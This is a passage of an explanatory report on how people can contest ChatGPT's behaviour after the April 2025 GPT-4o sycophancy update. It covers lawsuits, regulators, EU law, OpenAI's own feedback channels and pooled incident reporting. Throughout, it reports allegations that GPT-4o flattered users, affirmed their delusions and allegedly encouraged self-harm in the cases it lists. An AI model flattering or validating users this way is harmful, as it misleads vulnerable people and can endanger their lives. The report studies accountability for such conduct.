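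The protesters had a point, because attachment and delusion are different. A person can know that GPT-4o is software and still miss it, and Altman himself had written that most users keep a clear line between reality and fiction. Calling the protesters delusional also doesn't answer their argument. OpenAI had removed a product that people were paying for, without notice, and that was a fair complaint whatever their state of mind. A user's state of mind matters more when they say that GPT-4o was good for them, since someone in a delusion may be unable to judge that well. A study that followed GPT-4o's last users after 13 February, to see whether they became lonelier or better off without it, would test that claim much better than reading their posts, but nobody seems to have published one.

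## Courts, regulators and legal complaint rights, August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025, Altman answered the protest over GPT-4o in about a day. The parents of Adam Raine sued him and OpenAI later that month, and their case had not reached a verdict by December 2026. Altman could ignore users' posts, but he and OpenAI had to respond to the lawsuit. However, courts hear only certain kinds of complaints, and most of the objections users raised in April 2025 do not qualify.

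### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The Raines sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. On 6 November the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Four came from relatives of people who had died and three from survivors, including Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter.

The lawyers then asked for one judge to handle all eight cases. Their petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), sets out four main claims:

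- Strict product liability: ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings, and this caused an injury. The plaintiff does not have to show that OpenAI was careless.
- Negligence: OpenAI did not take reasonable care in designing ChatGPT or warning people about it.
- Unfair business practices: OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law.
- Wrongful death: OpenAI is responsible for a death and owes the relatives compensation.

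As part of their design claim, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI fostered dependence by giving ChatGPT a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". They say all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025.

The petition also says that all the cases concern the same version of the product. This is doubtful, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times without changing its name, and neither Raine nor Zane Shamblin died while the April update was in use. To prove a defect, the plaintiffs may have to show which version each person used and how it behaved, and OpenAI has most of those records.

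On 3 February 2026, 161 days after the Raines sued, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases, the original eight and four newer ones, and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. Coordination spares both sides from questioning the same witnesses many times, but it can make the first family to sue wait for the others.

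The group had about two dozen cases in July 2026, and lawyers told the court that it could reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon. KQED interviewed him about his 15-year-old son for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. People outside the United States can therefore use this route, at least if they find American lawyers willing to take the case.

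Some plaintiffs had tried to reach OpenAI before suing. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued in May 2026 over psychological harm. He alleges, according to Tech Observer, that he sent OpenAI four notifications about suicide in 2025 and got no response.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

The coordinated cases have produced no known verdict or settlement, and it is still unsettled whether strict product liability applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from such liability. The families answer that its design choices are product defects. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as applying traditional theories of product liability to a new technology. The plaintiffs concede in their petition that appeal courts have given little guidance.

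The most relevant earlier ruling comes from a suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The judge let strict liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

Flattery is hard to classify as either expression or design. "I'm proud of you" is expression, but OpenAI's decision to train the model on thumbs ratings, which made such sentences more common, looks much more like design. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to challenge the training, testing and memory features and to use individual replies as evidence of their effects. A user who objects only to the chatbot's cloying tone would struggle to separate design from expression, because the tone consists of the words.

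On 13 April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg in San Francisco let a separate suit against OpenAI proceed, brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Adams's son. OpenAI had sought a dismissal or pause because of the similar case in state court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling, which is five pages long according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, does not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death.

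Adams's case also shows that courts can hear claims on behalf of people who had no ChatGPT conversation of their own to post. Her estate can sue over what ChatGPT allegedly told her son, even though she was not part of those conversations.

### Proving that ChatGPT caused the harm

OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy and denied responsibility. According to Tuquero (2025) in PolitiFact, the company said Raine had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken terms of use that prohibit using it for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, called this attempt to shift liability disingenuous and said ChatGPT had "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said".

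The figure of 100 is hard to interpret without the total number of messages. According to the family's complaint, Raine was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. The chatbot may have referred him to help many times and still encouraged him in the messages in between.

His earlier risk factors are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because a civil court normally asks whether something is more likely than not. As before, let *p* be the share of users who have a crisis and *p*₀ the share who would have had one without ChatGPT. If nothing else is known about a particular case, the chance that ChatGPT caused it is

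(*p* − *p*₀) ÷ *p*

With the earlier illustrative figures of 0.07% and 0.06%, the chance that ChatGPT caused a given user's case is 0.01 ÷ 0.07, or about 14%. ChatGPT would then be causing 80,000 extra cases a week, but no single user could win on those statistics, because the chance exceeds one half only when ChatGPT more than doubles the risk.

Plaintiffs therefore depend on evidence about the individual. A transcript may show that someone had been recovering until the chatbot endorsed a delusion, or that the chatbot talked them out of seeking help. Such evidence can make a case much stronger than average. To use it, a family must put the dead person's medical history and most private conversations before a court, often with no assurance of winning.

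### What OpenAI may have to disclose

In a civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This process, called discovery, is the main advantage of a lawsuit over a social media post for anyone who wants to know why ChatGPT behaved as it did. The lawyers in the first eight cases expected to question at least 20 people from the companies, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of electronic records.

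A screenshot shows what ChatGPT wrote to one person, while internal documents could show how often it wrote such things, who knew, and what they decided to do. Georgetown Law's July 2025 list of questions included what staff messages revealed about known risks before the April update, what score a version needed in safety tests before launch, and how OpenAI checked that its corrections had worked. Lawyers can ask for records on each of these points if they matter to a claim. They could also ask for the Slack channel where the Model Behavior team discussed sycophancy and the usage figures OpenAI was watching on the weekend of 26 and 27 April.

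Discovery might also settle whether OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, which many critics believed but Lambert doubted. Messages about retention targets would be far better evidence than anything a user could post, and they might show that the flattery was unintended.

A court can also deal with selective quotation. OpenAI complained that the Raines' lawsuit contained "selective portions" of Adam Raine's chats, the same objection people had made to the April screenshots. OpenAI was able to respond by filing the full transcripts with the court.

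However, it filed them under seal, so the public cannot read them. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected their cases would also need complex protective orders, which typically restrict who may see the other side's documents. If the parties settle before trial, most of the records may never become public. The February order also barred motions about discovery while the cases were on hold, although both sides still had to discuss unresolved requests in good faith. People who posted in April 2025 got OpenAI's long explanation within about a week. The plaintiffs may get much better answers, but they may have to wait years for them and keep them confidential.

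### The Federal Trade Commission

Anyone can complain to the Federal Trade Commission for free, without a lawyer and without proving an injury. According to FedScoop, complaints go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that other law enforcement agencies also use. The FTC does not answer every complaint, and users can't sue OpenAI under the FTC Act themselves, because only the commission can enforce it.

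In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm, especially to children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The orders concern ChatGPT's use as a companion, so they are of little use to someone who dislikes its comments on a spreadsheet.

The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer, so the FTC can learn things that a user with a screenshot cannot. But the usual result is a general report, and the FTC has no duty to open a case afterward. The Utah mother complained about her son in March 2025, about six months before the orders, and nothing public connects her complaint to them.

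### The state attorneys general

In December 2025 more than 40 US state attorneys general, who can enforce their states' consumer protection laws, wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits and for procedures to report such outputs, much as companies report security breaches. They also asked companies to notify users who had received harmful outputs. Georgetown Law had already asked in July how OpenAI had informed people who used the April update.

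The letter covers ChatGPT, and its subject is closer to the April complaints than anything else in this section. The letter could not compel OpenAI to act, but a company that ignores such a letter risks a lawsuit from the people who signed it.

Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and, in June 2026, filed what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first state-led lawsuit against the company and Altman. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the lawsuits that followed on 14 October from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight states use the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share many identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts. Nine state courts may therefore consider similar claims and reach different conclusions.

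The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. The April complaint about flattery became part of the states' case almost 18 months later.

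It is only a part, since most of the harms the states describe are physical or could lead to physical harm. But a state alleging deception usually has an easier task than an injured user, because it can focus on whether the company's public statements were misleading and does not have to prove why a particular person died.

Either side could cite the Model Spec. A state could point out that OpenAI published a rule against sycophancy and then released a model it hadn't tested for sycophancy. OpenAI could reply that the document describes a goal, and that the company admits there that its models don't yet fully meet it.

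Users have little control over any of this. They can complain to an attorney general, who decides whether to sue and what to settle for. If a state wins an order that changes ChatGPT, the change may benefit all its residents, including those who never complained.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

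ChatGPT probably fits the definition, though a court would have to decide. It has a memory, talks like a person and isn't limited to one of the exempt purposes, and many users treat it as a companion. OpenAI could argue that it offers a general tool, but the definition depends on what the system can do, and a company that calls its chatbot a "helpful friend" can hardly deny its social uses.

The law requires operators to do the following:

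- Tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- Maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services.
- Remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexual content for them.

Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue. They can ask for a court order, their legal costs, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum matters because a user may find it hard to put a dollar value on distress.

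The law doesn't prohibit flattery. An early draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps against features that encourage more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. A user can sue if OpenAI has no procedure for handling suicidal messages, but not merely because ChatGPT praised a bad poem. The law also came too late to cover the April update.

### Complaint rights in the European Union

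Article 85 of the EU's AI Act allows any person or organization with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products against the rules. The complainant need not have suffered an injury. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision. The article was scheduled to apply from August 2026.

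The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the general-purpose models underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT. Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets "downstream providers", businesses that build their own products on those models, complain about them, but it does not extend this right to ordinary users. Under Article 75, the AI Office also supervises an AI system when one company makes both the system and the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A user could therefore reasonably argue that the AI Office is the right authority for a complaint about ChatGPT itself.

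The user would still need to name a rule that OpenAI had broken, and the Act has none against sycophancy. The closest is Article 5, which prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That might apply to a chatbot that talks people out of taking their medication, but probably not to one that overpraises a business plan, particularly since OpenAI described the flattery as a mistake.

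The Digital Services Act has much better complaint procedures, but they are for disputes about content moderation. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users challenge decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 21, users can then take the dispute to an independent body, which should normally decide within 90 days, though its decision isn't binding. An online platform stores what its users provide and makes it available to the public, whereas ChatGPT mostly writes replies for one person. Its tone also isn't a decision about that person's content.

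In late 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a very large search engine. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society, but it would not give users the procedures in Articles 20 and 21, which apply to platforms, not search engines. Those procedures are more useful for defending a complaint posted on social media. If X removed a European user's screenshot of ChatGPT, that user could challenge the removal.

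Data protection law gives individuals the strongest position. Under Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can complain for free to a national authority about unlawful use of their personal data. If the authority doesn't report on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can go to court. Authorities can also act quickly on their own initiative. On 30 March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information and a way to object to the use of data for training.

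Flattery is hard to challenge under a law about personal data. One possible argument relies on the rule that such data must be accurate. When ChatGPT told X user Josh Whiton that his IQ was between 130 and 145, it made an unfounded statement about an identifiable person. A European user in his position could ask for a correction. But an authority might regard the number as a guess the user had asked for, and a correction would fix that user's data without changing the chatbot's general behavior. Users can also ask for a copy of the data OpenAI holds about them, which could help relatives or researchers later, but this right doesn't let them see how much weight OpenAI gave to all users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

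### A flattering tone that has injured nobody

If a user finds ChatGPT's default tone too flattering but has suffered only irritation, none of these routes gives them a right to make OpenAI change it. Product liability and negligence require an injury. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, which excludes most free users. The user could complain to the FTC, but the commission would not have to respond.

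A paying user might have a claim for misleading advertising. In a proposed class action over the usage limits of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a federal magistrate judge in California let part of the case proceed because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The customers could sue over what they had paid for without showing that Claude had harmed their health. However, a court can check a usage limit more easily than a vague promise of a "balanced" or "helpful" chatbot, because the limit is a quantity. The remedy would also probably be money.

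Each person's claim would be small. If a lawyer needed to recover $900,000 to make a case worthwhile and each subscriber had lost $20, at least 45,000 subscribers would have to join. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use made this difficult because they required individual arbitration for most disputes with American consumers and barred class actions unless the user had opted out in time.

A less well-known provision of European consumer law comes closer. Directive 2019/770 covers digital services, including some that people pay for with personal data, and its Article 19 restricts changes that go beyond keeping a service up to standard. The contract must allow such a change and give a valid reason for it, and the company must inform consumers clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for a consumer, that person can end the contract within 30 days without charge and without proving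 an injury.

This might have applied to the April update, which OpenAI released without a list of changes, and more plausibly to the overnight removal of GPT-4o. But no public ruling seems to have applied it to a chatbot's personality, and a court might call a change of tone minor. The main remedy is a right to cancel, which monthly subscribers largely have already. A company can avoid triggering that right by letting people keep the old version at no extra cost. The protesters who wanted GPT-4o back would probably have preferred that to a refund.

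### The routes compared

The table applies the five questions from the start to each kind of route. The fourth column describes the FTC, and the last describes a GDPR complaint. A complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act would score more like an FTC complaint, since the authority must consider it but does not have to decide it.

| Question | Public post | Lawsuit | Regulator's complaint desk | Statutory complaint right |
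|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it, and at what cost? | Anyone with an account; free, but the chat becomes public and few posts spread | People with an injury the law recognizes, usually with a lawyer | Anyone; free | Anyone with a complaint about their own personal data; free |
| Must anyone answer? | No | Yes, OpenAI must respond in court | No | Yes, the authority must report progress or an outcome within three months |
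| Does the user get reasons? | Sometimes, if an executive chooses to give them | Yes, if a judge rules; not necessarily in a settlement | No | Usually, if the authority decides the case |
| What remedy follows, and for whom? | Possibly a change for all users; no compensation | Compensation for the plaintiff; possibly an order to change the product | None for the complainant; possibly a later case | Possibly an order about data; compensation only through a court |
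| Do a record and an appeal exist? | A scattered record; no appeal | A court file, partly sealed; an appeal to a higher court | Redacted complaints on request; no appeal | The authority's file; an appeal to a court |

Public posts do badly on every question except cost, but the users who posted in April got what they wanted within days. The following dates show how large the difference in speed has been:

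| Objection | Change | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint that Altman answered on X, 25 April 2025 | OpenAI starts withdrawing the April update, 28 April | 3 |
| Protest over the removal of GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 | The model is back for paying users, 12 August | 5 |
| Order from Italy's data protection authority, 30 March 2023 | ChatGPT returns with new privacy measures, 28 April | 29 |
| Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls, 29 September | 34 |
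| Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | A change ordered by the court | None known after 462 days, on 1 December 2026 |
| Utah mother's complaint to the FTC, March 2025 | A change traceable to the complaint | None known after more than 600 days |

These figures make public posts look slightly more effective than they are, because the first two rows are cases in which the posts worked. Reddit users also complained about the March version, but it remained the basis of ChatGPT's default model for 133 days after its release, until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The changes also differ in difficulty. OpenAI could restore an older model in April, while a court has to hear evidence about why someone died.

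The parental controls are the hardest row to interpret. No judge ordered them, and OpenAI did not tell Tuquero how long it had been working on them, so it may have started before the Raines sued. If the lawsuit did speed them up, it probably did so partly through publicity, as a very detailed public post might. The complaint quoted ChatGPT's replies, newspapers printed them, and OpenAI responded long before it had to argue its case to a judge.

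A voluntary change is also easier to undo than a court-ordered one. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 and removed it again in February 2026 without outside approval. If a court ordered the company to test every new model for sycophancy, it would have to keep doing so even after the public lost interest.

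## OpenAI's own ways of hearing objections, May 2025 to December 2026

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test its models for sycophancy, though no court is known to have ordered it to do so. In its two posts about the failure, the company also made several other promises, mostly about how it would hear about problems with ChatGPT's behavior or act on them.

### The promises and what became of them

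| Promise, April and May 2025 | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI lists sycophancy among its tests, without saying what score would stop a launch |
| Let faults in behavior block a launch | No case in the release notes |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for interested users | None in the release notes |
| Announce even subtle changes | Five notes on tone and style in 2026, but other changes came late or without a note |
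| Explain the known limitations of small updates | No drawbacks of the new tone listed in those five notes |
| Offer several default personalities | A choice of styles, with settings for warmth and emoji |
| Seek "broader, democratic feedback" on defaults | One survey of about 1,000 people |

OpenAI's promises about launches are the hardest to check. In its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI mentioned targeted tests for truthfulness and sycophancy. None of its launch tests tracked sycophancy in April 2025. It had also committed to blocking a launch on testers' impressions alone, even when the A/B test looked good. The release notes mention no such case, but that proves little, because OpenAI doesn't publish release notes for models it holds back.

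OpenAI reversed another update soon afterward without crediting users. On 6 June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old and was supposed to improve the length of replies, after automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. Such monitoring is faster than waiting for screenshots, but it probably works better for forbidden content than for excessive praise, which breaks no content rule.

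The alpha phase would have let volunteers comment on a new version before its release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* for the fall of 2026 list betas of features, such as text messages from its always-on agents, but no early test of a new personality. OpenAI may have invited testers privately.

OpenAI has become better at giving notice of small changes. When it announced a GPT-4o update in August 2024, it admitted that it didn't yet know how to describe the differences in detail. In 2026 it published notes on ChatGPT's tone and style in January, February, March (twice) and May. In one of them, it promised fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Altman introduced the February change on X with the words "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better", as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reported.

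OpenAI also made other changes before explaining them. On 10 January 2026 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, Extended, which some users chose for difficult questions. OpenAI's notes first listed the change 25 days later, on 4 February, when the company restored Extended.

OpenAI has kept its promise to list known limitations less well. A June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode warned of unintended sounds "resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". But none of the five notes on tone mentions a drawback, although a change in tone nearly always makes ChatGPT worse for somebody. The May note announces the removal of canvas, a writing and coding feature, but that is a separate change.

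### Choosing a tone

Three of the seven promises offered users a choice or a chance to be consulted. When OpenAI consults people, they give an opinion about how ChatGPT should treat everyone, and OpenAI decides what to do with it. A user who changes a setting gets the result at once, but only in their own chats. OpenAI did not promise to decide complaints, which would mean ruling on whether ChatGPT had treated a particular person wrongly and telling that person the outcome.

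OpenAI kept its promise of personality settings more fully than its other promises. By January 2026, users could choose a base style and tone in the Personalization menu, then adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. This combined the two approaches Joanne Jang had compared on Reddit, ready-made personalities and controls for individual traits. When OpenAI made the default personality more conversational that month, it directed users who wanted something else to the menu.

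For a person who finds ChatGPT gushing, this setting is better than a complaint procedure. It takes a minute, requires no proof, and doesn't impose one person's taste on others. In April 2025, it might have satisfied both the engineers who wanted a colder chatbot and the users who valued its kindness.

The warmth setting does much less about bad advice. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from a chatbot's agreement, not its warmth, so a user who turns down the warmth may still see a terrible plan endorsed in plainer words. The setting also helps only people who know they need it, and someone whose delusion ChatGPT is confirming has no reason to change it.

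Paying users can also postpone some changes. When OpenAI replaced the default model in May 2026, paying users could keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Later that month, the company gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3 and 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5. It had given GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice.

### Comments on the Model Spec

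A user who wants to change the rules for everyone can comment on the Model Spec through OpenAI's feedback form. OpenAI publishes the document with a log of changes. Any employee may comment or propose a revision, and a group from several departments approves the final text.

OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, in which it includes both the forms and criticism published elsewhere. It also says that failures in its models' behavior regularly lead to revisions. A screenshot on X can therefore lead to a new rule even if the person who posted it has never read the document.

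The March 2026 essay describes no replies to individual comments. Someone who writes in can compare the next version with the last one, but can't tell whether their comment led to a change or, if OpenAI rejected it, why. OpenAI had accepted a slightly stronger duty for a 2023 consultation in which 1,000 Americans ranked and proposed priorities for AI safety. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, the company agreed to "consider and respond to the outcomes", which meant answering the group's findings but not each participant.

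The revision that mattered most to people harmed in private came on 27 October 2025. It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, where models should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. A new section, "Respect real-world ties", discouraged language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI gave this section the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. OpenAI didn't say in its release note whether public comments influenced the changes.

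### The survey of 1,000 people

OpenAI's main attempt at democratic feedback was a survey. *Collective alignment* (2025), published on 27 August, explains that the company wanted the public's help because "the defaults of a model are powerful". OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

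Each participant got between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably disagree, with four possible replies to each. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to cover a range of opinions and taken the fourth from GPT-4o. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the four replies, gave their reasons, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built what it called a Model Spec Ranker. This was a reasoning model that read the document and ranked the same four replies accordingly. With GPT-5 Thinking in this role, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, which seems likely, four replies give

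4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6

pairs, and the average participant agreed with the ranker on nearly five of them. Someone ranking at random would agree on three.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that another model might interpret the document differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its reading. Some of the agreement might therefore come from that training rather than from the text.

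Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept the changes that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want ChatGPT to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

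The proposals then went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy and products already in development. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short summary on an AI company's website, lists the main results:

- OpenAI clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, because someone could use it for manipulation on a large scale.
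- It postponed a decision on erotica for adults, which participants had supported.

OpenAI recorded changes prompted by the survey in the Model Spec of 12 September 2025, 16 days after publishing the results. It also released the data so that others could check its conclusions.

The survey avoided the worst bias of public posts, since OpenAI recruited people who had no particular grievance. But it did little to address the complaint that had prompted the promise. OpenAI chose the questions and reported no disagreements about flattery. Participants also judged replies to prepared prompts rather than to their own. This made their judgments more detached, but it meant the survey couldn't show how people react when ChatGPT flatters them personally.

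The participants had no say in the outcome either. OpenAI didn't ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant, which it listed as a limitation of the study. It also conceded that a process with so many automated steps "may not offer enough legitimacy". It called the survey a first step. Its March 2026 essay mentions collective alignment as a continuing investment but reports no second round.

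### The expert council

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of outside experts on well-being. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, it began with eight members, mostly specialists in psychology, psychiatry and how people relate to technology. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six, with no mention of the other two.

The council meets regularly with staff on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It has an advisory role, and OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Before the council formally existed, some of its members helped OpenAI choose which parental controls to build first. They also influenced the wording of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress.

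Within hours of the council's introduction, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica. The members unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed them on the plans in January 2026, arguing that AI-generated erotica could encourage unhealthy dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation.

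In early March OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. One of those problems was age detection, which had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be

0.12 × 100,000,000 = 12,000,000

teenagers and children. The council may have strengthened the case for delay, but the age checks alone were a good reason to wait, and OpenAI still planned to release the feature later.

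The experts supported a restriction that the survey's participants would probably have relaxed. The survey's design partly explains the disagreement, because OpenAI asked people about erotica without asking them to consider child safety or emotional reliance. Neither group could bind the company, and OpenAI describes no way for individual users to bring a grievance to the council.

### Replies on X in 2026

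Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders and staff kept answering complaints on X. The best-known case of 2026 began when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra around the start of September and at first gave access only to business customers on its cybersecurity platform. Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on launch day, complained under the staff's posts on X. Altman apologized there and said he hoped people would have the model by the weekend, but couldn't promise it. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that OpenAI also offered to reset usage limits as compensation. By 7 September, all paying customers had access.

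Compensation has been rare. Nobody who followed ChatGPT's bad advice in April 2025 is known to have received any through a public post. But complaints about access are much easier to settle, because OpenAI knows who is waiting and what they paid for.

Another dispute about access ended on 29 October, when OpenAI canceled a cut in usage for some Pro subscribers that it had announced by email a month earlier. OpenAI gave no reason in the release note, so it's unclear whether complaints caused the reversal.

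One dispute about ChatGPT's behavior concerned its use of names. In September, some users complained on Reddit that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. OpenAI instructed the model to use names less. After the release of GPT-6.2 in November, a user on X reported that ChatGPT hadn't used their name in six conversations, although it had the name and the user's preferences. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel thanked the user, admitted that the company had "overcorrected", and announced a fix (Keverenge, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, 8 December 2026).

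The reply was prompt and honest, and it resembles Altman's "will fix" of April 2025. It also shows how a company can go back and forth between two sets of complaints. OpenAI changed the behavior for everyone when some users disliked hearing their names all the time, and again when others missed hearing them. A setting might have served both groups better.

OpenAI also fell slightly short of its promise to give notice in this case. None of the *ChatGPT Release Notes* from 29 September to 30 November mentions names. Some users asked ChatGPT itself, though a chatbot's account of its own instructions is a poor substitute for a release note. It told them it had instructions not to use their names unless they asked, and Bleuel's post suggests that this was roughly true.

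### An outside body for appeals

By contrast, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board that began taking cases in 2020. It hears appeals from users who disagree with the company's decision to remove a post or leave it up. The board selects a small number of cases, publishes its reasons, and can order Meta to reverse the decision. Meta has agreed to follow these orders unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the board's broader recommendations.

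A similar body for ChatGPT would need a different kind of case, since there is usually no deleted post to restore. It could review a conversation, decide whether ChatGPT had broken the Model Spec, and explain why. The user would then have a reasoned decision from someone other than OpenAI, which neither the council nor a reply on X provides. A board that hears a few cases a year can clarify a rule but sees too few conversations to measure how often a model breaks it.

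### Pooling reports

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a system for finding that out. They begin with the April update, noting that the public caught the fault because it was serious, widespread and well suited to going viral, and ask what subtler problems people might be missing.

Under their proposal, anyone affected by a particular AI system, including users' relatives, could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when they revealed a problem with the system. The researchers based the idea partly on the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, where officials look for events that people report more often than expected and then investigate them. For ChatGPT, they imagine OpenAI collecting transcripts with users' notes. If the reports showed dangerous flattery in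 a new version, OpenAI would restore the old one and examine why its tests had not caught the problem.

Existing collections of AI incidents don't show patterns well, because they rely largely on news stories about many unrelated systems. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that one such database makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns". A database of news stories would include the April update as an event, but not the thousands of ordinary chats in which it went wrong.

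Pooling separates a pattern from an anecdote by comparing the reports with the number of people who could have sent them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of users have a new version of ChatGPT, and that 25 of the first 100 reports of dangerous encouragement come from them. If the two versions were equally bad and users equally ready to report them, about 10 of the 100 would come from the new version, with a standard deviation of

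√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

so 25 is far too many to be chance. Relative to its number of users, the new version draws

(25 ÷ 10) ÷ (75 ÷ 90) = 3

times as many reports as the old one. A single screenshot of the new version, however shocking, could never establish this.

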